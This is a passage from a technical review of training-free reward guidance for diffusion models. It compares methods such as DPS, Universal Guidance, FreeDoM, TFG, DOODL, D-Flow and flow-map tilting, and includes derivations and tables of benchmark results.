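Ordinary guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise, perhaps because λ = 100 was too strong. Damped guidance averaged 0.045 higher than no guidance, but that gain is smaller than the uncertainty of 0.074 in the unguided average. The better of two unguided images averaged 0.857, which is higher than the average for a single image made with damped guidance. When the best of 16 images is kept, the methods are too close to separate. On this prompt, picking from several starting points raised the reward more than guiding a single one, but one prompt can't settle how useful guidance is for legible text. For a second prompt, with a sign reading "NEXT TRAIN MARS",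 Dandapanthula and Boffi published only pictures, which show a similar pattern.

### Does DPS sample, or does it maximise?

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, go further and argue that DPS searches at each step for the most probable next noisy sample given the measurement (maximising a posterior), rather than truly sampling. They tested this on 512 × 512 ImageNet pictures shrunk eightfold. As a reference, they used StableSR, a diffusion model trained to enlarge pictures, whose score should be close to the correct conditional score.

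At almost every setting tested, the DPS score was further from StableSR's score than the unconditional score was, even though the unconditional score does not use the measurement. The exception was a very small step size at high noise, where the DPS score was slightly closer but DPS produced poor images.

They also used the fact that the average of any true score is zero. The average of ∇ log p under p is ∫ p (∇p / p) dx = ∇ ∫ p dx, which is zero because the last integral is always 1. The table gives the size of the average over 1,000 noisy samples at the start of sampling, where ζ is the DPS step size. With a finite number of samples, even a true score would give about 0.4 rather than exactly zero.

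| Method | Size of average score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DPS, ζ = 0.05 | 0.41 | 131.0 |
| DPS, ζ = 0.3 | 0.51 | 150.5 |
| DPS, ζ = 1.2 | 1.47 | 133.0 |
| DPS, ζ = 4.8 | 5.86 | 58.5 |
| StableSR | 0.39 | 29.1 |

DPS gave good images only at ζ = 4.8, where its guided score was least like a real score. At that setting it also gave nearly the same image every time. Over 50 runs on the same input, pixels varied with a standard deviation of 0.045, against 0.394 for StableSR. (The paper gives the same figure, 0.3939, for StableSR's average score and for its pixel variation, so one of them may be a copying error. The sample images do show much less variety from DPS.)

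If DPS is really a maximiser, doing the maximisation properly should improve its results. Xu and colleagues replaced its single gradient step with several. After each gradient step, they moved the sample back to the distance from the predicted mean at which an ordinary random step would land. They report substantially better restorations.

Low variety alone doesn't establish their reading that DPS maximises the posterior. Dandapanthula and Boffi's formula also predicts low variety, since the variance shrinks exponentially as λ grows and DPS works best with very strong guidance. In the worked example with λ = 1, the most probable value under the tilted distribution is 2.0, but the guided samples gather around 3.23. They have the narrow spread of a maximiser's output but aren't at the maximum of the posterior. DPS might be better described as increasing the reward step by step while the denoiser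 limits the increase.

This may not matter in restoration if one good image is enough. It matters when people use the spread of samples to measure uncertainty, as they might with a medical scan, because DPS would then understate the uncertainty. Image-quality measures such as FID can't detect the problem. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, therefore built test signals for which a slower, established method can draw correct posterior samples for comparison. They can also replace the trained denoiser with a nearly exact one, so that any remaining error comes from the guidance approximation or the sampler. Their signals contain occasional large jumps, as real images do. They warn that mixtures of Gaussians, the usual test data, rarely produce such extremes and can make a sampler look better than it is. The same caution applies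 to the Gaussian results above.

### Could a better algorithm reach the target?

Guided samples probably miss the intended distribution for some models and rewards. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proved that some posteriors take more than polynomial time to sample, even when the diffusion model is accurate and fast. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

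The idea is to build a hard inversion problem into the data. Let each data point contain a random string s of +1s and −1s together with f(s), where f is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but hard to invert. Such points are easy to generate by picking s and computing f(s). Suppose the measurement reveals f(s). A posterior sample must then contain a matching s, so a fast posterior sampler would invert f.

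In this simple version, the scores at intermediate noise levels might be hard to compute, and then no good diffusion model of the data would exist. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by encoding each entry of f(s) in a number that follows a bell curve but can only take values on an evenly spaced grid. The entry determines whether the grid is shifted by half a space. Moderate noise blurs the grid away and makes the score simple. At low noise, the score is easy to compute because the nearest grid point is obvious. A neural network of modest size can therefore represent the scores at every noise level.

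The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which generates unguided samples until one matches the measurement. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of measured values. Gupta and colleagues show that, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, no general method can be much faster.

The result also limits particle resampling, a more compute-intensive way to sample from the tilted distribution that runs many samples side by side and repeatedly copies the promising ones. Resampling becomes exact as the number of particles grows, but in the worst case no polynomial number is enough. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses this method and chooses, for each prompt, the smallest λ at which the average reward under the tilted distribution reaches a set level. Of all distributions that reach that level, the resulting tilted distribution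 has the smallest KL divergence from the model's own.

Even the simple partition-problem reward, −(w·x)², is hard, yet Moitra and colleagues could sample efficiently with the opposite sign. The reason is an identity called the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform:

exp(y²/2) = E[exp(zy)], where z is drawn from N(0, 1)

With y = w·x, the left side is the factor by which a positive quadratic reward reweights the data. The right side is an average of the factors for linear rewards, which are easy to sample. The algorithm picks z with the appropriate probability and then samples with the linear reward z(w·x). For exp(−y²/2), the corresponding identity needs imaginary values of z, so it no longer describes a mixture of distributions. The method also works for a sum of several positive squares, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of squares, and the problem becomes intractable again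 if that number is unbounded.

*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, by the same team, extends the method to any convex reward (one that curves upwards everywhere) that depends on only k linear combinations of the pixels. The algorithm uses tangent planes to build a smooth upper bound on the reward. To sample with this bound as the reward, it chooses one plane and samples with the corresponding linear reward. A rejection step then corrects for the gap between the bound and the true reward. The number of planes can be as high as (1 + 4LR)^k, where L is the steepness of the reward and R is the range of its inputs. With LR = 5, that is 441 planes for k = 2 but about 17 trillion for k = 10. The guarantee doesn't cover rewards such as ImageReward, which depend on the whole picture and are not convex.

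The paper also considers a different target. The tilted distribution is optimal when closeness to the model is measured by KL divergence. If closeness is instead measured by how far each sample has to move (the Wasserstein distance), the optimal distribution comes from drawing an ordinary sample x and moving it to the point y that maximises r(y) minus a penalty for the distance from x to y. With a squared-distance penalty, this optimisation is easy for any concave reward, including −(w·x)².

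However, it reaches a different target. In the paper's example, the data form two equal clusters centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². The tilted distribution reduces the left cluster's share from 50% to 11% and keeps it near −2. The Wasserstein version keeps both shares at 50% but moves the left cluster to 0, in the gap between the original clusters, where the model rarely produces samples.

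## What do universal guidance and the unified frameworks add?

Like DPS, Universal Guidance and the methods that followed it approximate the finished image's reward by scoring the clean-image estimate x̂_0. They add a second way to apply the reward gradient, directly to x̂_0, and repeat each guided step several times at the same noise level. These additions let ordinary object detectors and face recognisers steer a diffusion model. But each new reward still needs its own tuning, and in the largest benchmark the methods mostly failed on the hardest targets.

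### The parts of Universal Guidance

In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) wanted one sampler that accepts any differentiable network as its guide. They express the request as a loss ℓ(c, f(x)), where f is the network, c is its desired output, such as a map of which pixels belong to a dog, and ℓ measures the mismatch between c and f(x). The reward is −ℓ.

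Forward guidance is essentially the DPS gradient. It changes the noise estimate to

ε̃ = ε̂ + λ s_t ∇_{x_t} ℓ(c, f(x̂_0))

Bansal and colleagues found that forward guidance sometimes kept the image realistic but matched the request poorly. Raising λ often made sampling unstable, because the sample left the region of realistic images faster than the denoiser could bring it back.

Backward guidance works on the clean-image estimate itself. Starting from Δ = 0, it takes m steps of gradient descent on ℓ(c, f(x̂_0 + Δ)) to find a change Δ that satisfies the guide. It then translates Δ into a change in the noise estimate. The noisy sample is still the same, so x_t = a_t (x̂_0 + Δ) + s_t ε̃ must hold, which gives

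ε̃ = ε̂ − (a_t / s_t) Δ

With the flow-matching schedule, the DDIM rule then moves the next sample by an extra (t − u)/t · Δ. Each step goes part of the way towards the improved image, and the last step, where u = 0, goes all the way. The gradient never passes through the denoiser, so a descent step takes less compute than forward guidance. With m = 1, backward guidance amounts to treating the denoiser Jacobian as the identity. (The names come from the forward and backward Euler methods for differential equations and have nothing to do with backpropagation.)

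The remaining part is self-recurrence. After a guided step from level t to level u, the sampler adds enough noise to return to t:

x_t′ = (a_t / a_u) x_u + √(s_t² − (a_t s_u / a_u)²) ε′

The factor a_t / a_u shrinks the image content to its proper size for level t, and the square root term adds the missing noise. The sampler then repeats the guided step from x_t′, taking k guided steps in total at each noise level. Bansal and colleagues added this repetition because guided images often contained artefacts that a smaller λ didn't remove. For complex guides, sometimes no value of λ gave a realistic image that also matched the guide well.

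*Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (2023) reuses backward guidance and recurrence with a reward learned from people's judgements.

### Results with off-the-shelf guides

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2024) added measurements in the conference version of *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*. They gave Stable Diffusion a text prompt and guided it using only forward guidance and self-recurrence. In the table, mIoU is the average overlap between requested and detected regions, and mAP@50 is a detection score that counts a box as correct if it overlaps its target by at least half. CLIP similarity measures how well the image still matches its prompt.

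| Guide | λ | k | Match with the request | CLIP similarity, unguided | CLIP similarity, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network | 400 | 10 | mIoU 0.898 | 0.247 | 0.249 |
| Face recogniser | 20,000 | 2 | Face similarity 0.642 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| Object detector | 100 | 3 | mAP@50 0.634 | 0.263 | 0.246 |
| Style of a reference picture | 6 | 6 | Pictures only | no figure | no figure |

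A face similarity above 0.5 generally means that two pictures show the same person, so the face guide worked. It lowered CLIP similarity by 0.05. Bansal and colleagues regard the changes in CLIP similarity as minimal, but in their tests of segmentation strength they took a slightly smaller drop as a sign that the image was following the prompt less closely. At least in those strength tests, the segmentation score isn't a held-out reward, because the guiding network also did the scoring.

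*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* tests a classifier only in combination with other guides. It starts with a photograph that has a region blanked out, then uses backward guidance to keep the visible pixels and a noise-conditional classifier to fill the gap with a dog. A segmentation network then makes the dog fit the gap's outline. The paper supports this with only a few pictures.

Backward guidance improved results for an ImageNet model without text prompts, where only the object detector guided generation. It raised mAP@50 from 0.39 to 0.90 for one layout of boxes and from 0.18 to 0.36 for another. These gains are large, but the test was small, with only two layouts.

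### FreeDoM and the middle of the run

A month after Universal Guidance, *FreeDoM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a similar method in terms of energy functions. An energy E(c, x_t) is a number that falls as the noisy sample x_t fits condition c better, and the corresponding probability is proportional to exp(−λE). FreeDoM approximates the energy by a distance D(c, x̂_0), such as the distance between the face-recognition features of x̂_0 and those of a reference photograph. After each ordinary step, it subtracts ρ_t ∇_{x_t} D(c, x̂_0), where ρ_t is a step size. This is again forward guidance. When there are several conditions, FreeDoM uses a weighted sum of their distances.

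On a model trained only on faces, this worked within 100 sampling steps. On an ImageNet model, the images often had little to do with the condition. For instance, CLIP guidance towards "orange" produced images of other things. The paper's explanation is that a model of varied images can go in many more directions at each step, so its own score more easily pulls the sample away from the condition. Repeating the steps, a technique called time travel, fixed the problem.

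Repetition matters only in the middle range of noise levels. Early in the run, x̂_0 is too blurred for its gradient to be useful, and late in the run the image hardly changes. Most of the content appears in between, in what Jiwen Yu and colleagues call the semantic stage, so FreeDoM repeats steps only there. The boundaries of this stage differ between models, and the user has to find them by experiment.

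The FreeDoM paper compares its method with TediGAN, a GAN-based method that needs training for its conditions, on 1,000 faces for each of three kinds of condition. FreeDoM matched sketches more closely (a distance of 33.3 against 48.6) and had a lower FID (71.0 against 91.1). It also matched segmentation maps more closely, with nearly the same FID. The distances are computed with the same networks that guided FreeDoM, which gives it an advantage on that measure.

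FreeDoM took about 84 seconds to generate a 512 × 512 picture in a chosen style, while Universal Guidance took 40 minutes on the same type of GPU. If Universal Guidance used its published setting of k = 6 for style, fewer repetitions could explain at most a sixfold difference, so the number of sampling steps probably differed too. FreeDoM had trouble with fine structure on ImageNet, such as following an edge drawing.

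### Why repeating a step helps

Self-recurrence multiplies the compute needed for sampling. With 100 noise levels and k = 10, the denoiser runs 1,000 times instead of 100, and forward guidance adds a backward pass to each run. Repeating ten times at only 40 of the levels would reduce the number of denoiser runs to 460.

Bansal and colleagues argue that repetition helps because it lets the sampler explore more images at one noise level, which gives it more chances to find one that is realistic and satisfies the guidance objective. Shen and colleagues emphasise error correction. Guidance pushes noisy samples away from the distribution that the denoiser learned, and adding fresh noise and denoising again brings them back.

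The algebra behind this appears in a paper by de Lambilly, Baturin and colleagues (2026), *Fine-tuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation*. Let b² be the variance of the noise that takes the sample from u back to t. With DDPM steps, one round trip changes the noisy sample to

x_t′ = x_t + b² × (score at x_t) + fresh noise

After k such trips and a final step down, the sample has moved as if by one step k + 1 times as large, using the average of the k + 1 scores computed along the way. According to De Lambilly's team, this average is a better guide than any single score, but the total variance of the added noise grows with k.

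The noise is less of a problem than this suggests, because each new score pulls the sample back after the noise moves it. When the steps are short, the fresh noise has a variance of about 2b², and the round trip becomes a step of Langevin dynamics, a standard way to sample from a distribution by following its score and adding noise. Suppose the data follow N(0, 1), the schedule keeps the overall variance at 1, and b² is 0.1. Each unguided round trip then removes 10% of any displacement left over from earlier steps, and ten remove about 65%.

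With guidance, however, the same process brings the sample closer to the distribution proportional to p_t(x_t) exp(λ r(x̂_0)). This distribution differs from the noised version of the tilted distribution, so repetition can correct errors from earlier noise levels but can't remove the Jensen gap at the current one.

Researchers disagree about how large k should be. Bansal and colleagues concluded that a larger k always improves quality and that only the compute budget limits how large it can be. In their segmentation test with λ = 200, raising k from 2 to 10 increased mIoU from 0.87 to 0.89 and CLIP similarity from 0.24 to 0.25. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *TFG* that FID got worse in experiments with class labels when k was too large, for example 10. They attribute this to errors in the current guidance, which accumulate with each repetition while the inherited errors shrink, and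 they recommend a k of at most 4.

### TFG: one algorithm with many settings

By 2024 there were several training-free methods, each tested on different tasks and mostly judged by eye. Ye and colleagues combined them into a single algorithm called TFG, for training-free guidance. Like loss-guided diffusion, TFG smooths the reward by averaging over noisy copies of its input:

h(x) = log E[exp(r(x + γ s_t z))], where z is standard Gaussian noise

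When γ = 0, h is simply the reward. Next, TFG computes a change Δ to the clean-image estimate by starting at zero and repeating Δ ← Δ + μ_t ∇h(x̂_0 + Δ) a set number of times. The next sample is

x_u = (ordinary step) + (a_u / a_t) ρ_t ∇_{x_t} h(x̂_0) + a_u Δ

The ρ term is forward guidance and the Δ term is a form of backward guidance. The whole step can then repeat, as in self-recurrence. Each earlier method is this procedure with some parts switched off.

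| Method | Gradient on x_t (ρ) | Gradient on x̂_0 (μ) | Smoothing (γ) | Steps per noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Loss-guided diffusion | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Manifold-preserving guidance, without its projection | no | yes, one iteration | no | 1 |
| FreeDoM | yes | no | no | any number |
| Universal Guidance | yes | yes, any number of iterations | no | any number |
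| TFG | yes | yes, any number of iterations | yes | any number |

TFG's best setting is at least as good as the best setting of any method it contains, but it has to be found by search. Ye and colleagues made the search manageable by fixing the shape of the schedules first. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet labels, strengths that grow as the noise falls worked better than constant ones, and constant ones worked better than shrinking ones, whatever the other settings were. Only γ and the overall scales of ρ and μ then need to be tuned. The search starts with all three very small and doubles each in turn to make new candidates. It generates a small batch with every candidate, keeps the best few and repeats.

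They also found that the number of noisy copies used for smoothing hardly matters. In one test, accuracy was 65.8% with one copy and 64.9% with four. More copies should have helped if they worked by estimating the average over possible clean images. The lack of improvement fits Shen and colleagues' objection that such copies look nothing like those images.

### The benchmark

Ye and colleagues compared the six methods on 16 tasks with 40 targets, using seven diffusion models for images, molecules and audio. The experiments took more than 2,000 GPU-hours. All methods took one guided step per noise level. For tasks with class labels or face attributes, a separate classifier evaluated the results. The table shows a selection of the results. LPIPS measures perceptual distance to the original picture, and the audio score measures distance to the original recording.

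| Task | Measure | Best earlier method | TFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deblurring cats | LPIPS, lower is better | 0.177 (manifold-preserving) | 0.150 |
| Style transfer | Style distance, lower is better | 4.08 (manifold-preserving) | 3.16 |
| Filling gaps in audio | Distance, lower is better | 41.3 (FreeDoM) | 36.3 |
| Faces of a given gender and age | Accuracy | 75.1% (Universal Guidance) | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 classes | Accuracy | 50.1% (DPS) | 52.0% |
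| ImageNet classes | Accuracy | 38.8% (DPS) | 40.9% |
| Bird species | Accuracy | 1.07% (Universal Guidance) | 1.27% |

TFG scored best on 15 of the 16 tasks, with an average gain of 8.5% over the best earlier method on each. The paper's text also gives an average of 7.4%, but the 16 gains it lists average 8.5%. These gains are relative, so an improvement of only 0.2 percentage points for bird species counts as 18.7%. Manifold-preserving guidance did slightly better than TFG on the remaining task, which involved a molecular property. TFG's range includes that method's settings, so the search for TFG's settings must have missed a better one.

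The results for DPS and FreeDoM show how much performance depends on tuning. The two are the same method when they take one step per noise level, according to Ye and colleagues' own theorem. Yet DPS reached 38.8% accuracy on ImageNet and FreeDoM 19.7%, while FreeDoM was much better at deblurring (0.245 against 0.390). Only the choice of guidance strengths and details of the code can explain these gaps, which are far larger than most of TFG's gains.

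Success stayed low wherever the target was a specific class. Repetition helped, as the next table shows.

| Target | 1 step per level | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classes | 52.0% | 66.8% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet classes | 40.9% | 52.3% | 59.8% |
| Bird species | 1.27% | 1.66% | 2.24% |

On CIFAR-10, guidance with a noise-conditional classifier reached 85%, which even four times the computation didn't match. The ImageNet figures cover only four of the thousand classes. In the bird experiment, the guide was a classifier of 525 species, and the generator was an ImageNet model trained on only some of them. Pictures guided towards the fairy tern, a seabird with a black cap, were often just round black shapes. Rare combinations of attributes were also harder to generate. Blond men make up 1% of the face data set, and 46.7% of the images guided towards them were correct, compared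 with 92.2% for women with other hair colours.

To find out why class guidance was so difficult, Ye and colleagues ran the training-free methods with a noise-conditional classifier whose noise-level input they fixed at zero. The images were much less messy than with a classifier trained only on clean images. Training on noisy images apparently smooths a classifier's gradient in a way that training only on clean ones does not.

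The benchmark's ImageNet FID values, between 176 and 239, come from samples of 256 images, and small samples inflate FID. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) reran parts of the benchmark and found lower values on CIFAR-10 after increasing the sample from 512 images to 50,000.

### Learning the schedule from examples

TFG's search assumes a fixed shape for the schedule. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon, October 2026) instead learns a separate guidance strength for every sampling step. The method, LEEGS, runs guided sampling on 30 training examples and measures the loss of the clean-image estimate after each step. It then adjusts the strengths by gradient descent to reduce the sum of these losses. Using the final loss alone worked poorly because its gradient with respect to the early strengths is tiny.

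The exact gradient includes second derivatives of the network because changing one guidance strength changes every later guidance gradient. LEEGS omits this effect, which cuts the compute needed for training to about a quarter. After training, the schedule adds no compute to sampling.

The table compares schedules at 100 sampling steps. The image columns give LPIPS on ImageNet pictures. The other columns give the relative error in solving two physics equations from measurements at about 3% of the points. In the physics tests, the constant schedule used twice as many network evaluations.

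| Schedule | 4× enlargement | Motion deblurring | Poisson equation | Helmholtz equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.488 | 0.595 | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Linear increase | 0.355 | 0.380 | 22.2% | 37.7% |
| Linear decrease | 0.609 | 0.609 | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| Learned | 0.319 | 0.310 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

An increasing schedule was the best of the simple ones for images, in line with Ye and colleagues' result, but it was the worst for these equations, so no fixed shape suits every task. On ImageNet restoration, the learned schedule with 100 steps had a lower LPIPS than DPS with 1,000 steps on all five tasks. On face photographs, it was only slightly better than a tuned linear increase (0.217 against 0.218 for enlargement), so much of the benefit there comes from increasing the guidance strength over time.

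LEEGS automates tuning, but it needs a new training run for each task and number of steps, and all images in a task then share one schedule. When Barthakur and colleagues trained a 100-step schedule for enlarging face images, the results eventually got worse as the guidance strengths adapted to the loss. A penalty on large strengths fixed this but added another setting. They didn't test guidance with class labels or models of human preference, where the measured reward is a less reliable sign of quality than in restoration.

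### Rewards that pull in different directions

Tuning gets harder when several rewards apply at once. FreeDoM adds their gradients with fixed weights, and its developers warn that the results may be poor when conditions conflict. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance*, published in May 2026 by Xuehui Yu and colleagues, addresses this case. Their bound on the error of guided sampling contains a term proportional to

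G(G − 1) μ² (1 − cos φ)

averaged over the run. Here G is the number of rewards, μ is the length of each gradient, and cos φ is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of gradients. The term is zero when all gradients point the same way. For gradients at right angles, it is 2μ² with two rewards and 12μ² with four.

Guidance can be correct even when the value is large. If the data are Gaussian and the rewards are linear, adding the gradients gives the exact guidance term whatever the angles between them. With real images, though, adding the gradients for "more red" and "more like a dog" may push the sample towards an image that is neither a realistic dog nor a realistic red object.

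Their method uses the angle as a warning signal. It computes 1 − cos φ at each step and converts it to a weight w between 0 and 1. The guidance is then

(1 − w) × (sum of the reward gradients) + w × (output of a small trained network)

The small network learns from guided sampling runs to approximate the exact guidance term. The sampler uses the low-compute gradients when the rewards agree and relies mostly on the network when they conflict.

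In a robot manipulation test, the method raised the success rate from 9% with ordinary guidance to 61% and reduced constraint violations by 78%. In image editing, it preserved people's identity 25.4% better than the comparison methods. However, it requires training an extra network, which using off-the-shelf rewards was meant to avoid.

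## What is gained by differentiating through the rest of the sampling chain?

The clean-image estimate is a one-step guess at the finished image, and at high noise it is too blurry for most reward models to score sensibly. A sampler can instead finish the image, compute its reward and backpropagate through every step. The gradient is then computed on an image the model would produce, and the chain of steps filters out many unrealistic changes. This takes minutes per image with an ordinary sampler. Flow maps, which jump from a noisy sample to a finished one in a single evaluation, have cut the time to seconds.

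### Fifty steps in memory

A deterministic sampler such as DDIM maps the starting noise x_1 to a single image x_0, so the reward of the finished image is a function of x_1. By the chain rule, the gradient of this function is the reward gradient at x_0 multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of each step, last step first. An optimiser uses this gradient to change the noise slightly, the sampler generates the whole image again, and the process repeats. Best-of-n also searches over starting noise, but without gradients. DRaFT, a fine-tuning method, uses the same backward pass to train the model's weights.

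*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this backward pass needs close to a terabyte of memory for 50 steps of a large model. There are three ways to reduce this memory use.

Gradient checkpointing stores only the noisy sample at each step and recomputes the step's intermediate results when the backward pass reaches it. A Stable Diffusion latent for a 512 × 512 picture has 16,384 numbers, so the latents for 50 steps take about 3 megabytes. Peak memory falls to roughly that of a single step, but the network runs twice per step instead of once.

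Invertible sampling also avoids storing the noisy samples, by recomputing each one from the next. DDIM can't do this exactly, because its step from x_t to x_u uses the network's output at x_t, and x_t is unknown on the way back. Wallace's team used EDICT, a sampler that carries two copies of the noisy sample. Each step updates the first copy using the network's output at the second, then updates the second using the output at the new first copy. On the way back, the program runs the network on the new first copy to recover the old second copy, then runs it on the old second copy to recover the old first copy. EDICT also mixes the two copies slightly at each step, which simple algebra can undo.

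The remaining approach treats sampling as a continuous path, dx_t/dt = v(x_t, t). Let p_t be the gradient of the final reward with respect to x_t. It obeys the adjoint equation

dp_t/dt = −(∂v/∂x_t)ᵀ p_t, with p_0 = ∇r(x_0)

A solver can integrate this equation from t = 0 back to t = 1 while retracing the path of x_t, so memory doesn't grow with the number of steps. With finite steps, the retraced path differs slightly from the original, which causes error in the gradient.

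In practice, most implementations use checkpointing. According to *DITTO* (2024), a paper on steering music generators, even the released code of Wallace's method uses it instead of inversion. EDICT runs the network twice per step and checkpointing doubles that, so one gradient takes four times as many network runs as plain backpropagation, or 200 for a 50-step sampler. True inversion would save more memory but take 300 runs.

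### DOODL

Wallace's method is called DOODL, for Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents. Most of its details are meant to keep the optimised noise close to ordinary noise. After every update, it averages the two EDICT copies and rescales the result to the length of the original noise. It also limits each gradient entry to 0.001, adds a little fresh noise, and averages the reward over 16 random crops, as the CLIP notebooks did.

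Wallace and colleagues compared DOODL with one-step guidance, which computes the reward on the clean-image estimate. In one test, they used classifiers of bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types to guide Stable Diffusion toward classes that it generates poorly. DOODL lowered the FID against real pictures of each class by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft, while one-step guidance raised it by 6.1%, 0.3% and 13.7%, respectively. In another test, the reward was CLIP similarity to a photograph of a particular dog, and the prompt put the dog somewhere new, such as in a bucket. For 14% of DOODL's images, most raters agreed that the image showed the same dog in the right setting, compared with 1% of images from one-step guidance and 2% of unguided images.

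The extra computation barely helped with aesthetic scores. Over 128 comparisons, people preferred DOODL's image 48% of the time and the one-step image 45% of the time, and DOODL was more likely to distort the content. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the aesthetic predictor responds to vivid colour and contrast, which a crude gradient can produce, while a bird's markings need a more exact one.

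### D-Flow and the filter in the chain

Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, applied the same idea to flow-matching models and worked out why the results tend to stay realistic. One sampling step from level t to level u is

x_u = (u/t) x_t + (1 − u/t) x̂_0

so its Jacobian is (u/t) I + (1 − u/t) J, where J is the denoiser Jacobian. The gradient therefore passes through J's covariance filter at every noise level on the path, whereas DPS applies it at the current level alone.

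Let M be the product of all the step Jacobians. Moving the starting noise by a small multiple of Mᵀ∇r moves the finished image by the same multiple of M Mᵀ∇r. If the data are Gaussian with variance V along some direction, the exact flow multiplies the noise by √V in that direction, so M Mᵀ multiplies the reward gradient by V. For equal reward gradients, the image therefore moves a hundredth as far along a direction with V = 0.01, where real images hardly vary, as along one with V = 1.

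Ben-Hamu and colleagues mostly relied on the filter alone, without an explicit penalty on images that are improbable under the model. They doubted that such a penalty would work, because their ImageNet model assigned a photograph a higher likelihood after they had blanked out a square in the middle.

D-Flow uses checkpointing and a sampler with only six network evaluations, but it still took 5 to 15 minutes to generate one 128 × 128 image on a V100 GPU. With large text-to-image and audio models, it took up to 40 minutes. On restoration without measurement noise, it had the lowest FID for filling in a missing centre (4.14, against 5.40 for the best competing method) and for doubling the resolution (2.50 against 3.05). For deblurring, its FID was higher than the best competing method's (2.37 against 1.62).

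The molecule results call for more caution. D-Flow steered one unconditional model towards a target polarizability with an average error of 1.39, compared with 2.37 for the best model trained specifically for that property. But the same property predictor was used both to guide the molecules and to measure their errors. Averaged across six properties, 59% of guided molecules were stable, compared with 72% without guidance. Errors were about equally low for stable and unstable molecules, so the unstable ones don't explain the improvement.

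### One evaluation instead of a chain

X_t(x_t) denotes the finished image that the deterministic sampler would reach from x_t. A flow map computes it in one network evaluation. The clean-image estimate also takes one evaluation, but it gives an average instead of one sharp image.

In the toy data set of −1s and +1s, the flow map's endpoint X_t(x_t) is +1 for any positive x_t and −1 for any negative one, even where the clean-image estimate is close to 0. With the reward x_0², every endpoint scores 1, so the spurious gradient that DPS produces disappears. But if the reward is higher at +1 than at −1, a small change in x_t still doesn't move the endpoint, so the gradient is zero and half the samples end at −1, whatever share the tilted distribution puts there. The flow map predicts the endpoint of only one path, while the value function depends on every clean image that could have been noised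 to x_t.

Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* by adding particle resampling. Their method, flow map trajectory tilting, gives a noisy sample the provisional reward (1 − t) r(X_t(x_t)), which is zero at pure noise and the full reward at t = 0. It adds the gradient of this reward to the score in a stochastic sampler and weights each sample to correct the remaining error. For most look-aheads, the weight involves awkward derivatives. A flow map avoids them because the predicted endpoint stays fixed as a sample moves along its deterministic path, so the log weight is the endpoint's reward accumulated over the run. Resampling with these weights gives the tilted distribution in the limit.

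One test used 10,000 samples on a two-dimensional ring, with a reward that favoured a zigzag. The flow map version resampled 6 times in 500 steps and reproduced the zigzag. Guidance on the clean-image estimate resampled more than 150 times and produced shapeless blobs. Such frequent resampling suggests that a few samples held most of the weight.

For images, Sabour and colleagues switched to a search that keeps the highest-scoring samples, so the outputs no longer follow the tilted distribution. The table gives results on UniGenBench++, a set of 600 prompts. One vision-language model supplied the reward and a different one graded the images. The score is the percentage of images that met each criterion, averaged over the criteria.

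| Method | Score | NFE |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unguided | 61.8 | 180 |
| FLUX.1-dev, best-of-n | 73.8 | 11,520 |
| Tilting with the clean-image estimate | 72.9 | 11,520 |
| Tilting with a one-step flow map | 74.9 | 3,840 |
| Tilting with a two-step flow map | 75.6 | 6,720 |

The two one-step rows come closest to a held-out comparison between DPS's clean-image estimate and a flow map, because both used the same search. The flow map gained two points with a third of the evaluations, while the clean-image estimate did slightly worse than best-of-n. However, plain best-of-n with FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of the same generator, beat every method in the table. Sabour and colleagues expect selection to fail on requests far outside a model's usual output, such as a clock showing exactly 4:45, and their pictures support this. They also had to write detailed questions for the reward model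 because the search exploited loosely worded ones.

### Guidance as a control problem

Huang and colleagues guide a single path, and they give up the tilted distribution as the target. Their method, flow map reward guidance, starts from a problem in control theory: find the gentlest set of pushes that takes a given starting noise to a high-reward image. If u_t is the push added to the sampler's velocity, the aim is to minimise

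∫ ‖u_t‖² / (2λ) dt − r(x_0)

The integral, taken over the whole run, is the price of pushing, and a larger λ makes pushing cheaper. At the optimum, each push is λ times the reward gradient at the end of the guided path, carried back through that path's Jacobian. This is circular, because nobody knows where the guided path ends until the guidance is finished. Huang and colleagues therefore use the unguided flow map:

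u_t = λ M_tᵀ ∇r(X_t(x_t)), where M_t is the Jacobian of X_t

A short calculation justifies the substitution. Suppose the sampler can apply a push u only now, for a brief time δ. The push incurs a penalty of ‖u‖²δ/(2λ). It moves the endpoint by M_t u δ and so raises the reward by δ ∇r · M_t u. Maximizing the reward gain minus the penalty gives the formula above. The formula is greedy because each push is chosen without accounting for later ones. For small λ this matters little, since the error is of order λ².

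DPS fits the same scheme, with a single Euler step from t to 0 in place of the flow map. In flow matching, that step lands on the clean-image estimate that DPS uses. Treating DPS as greedy ascent on the reward explains its behaviour better than the tilted distribution does, because greedy ascent should produce high rewards and little variety. D-Flow corresponds to applying the guidance only at t = 1, before sampling begins, so it cannot correct the path later.

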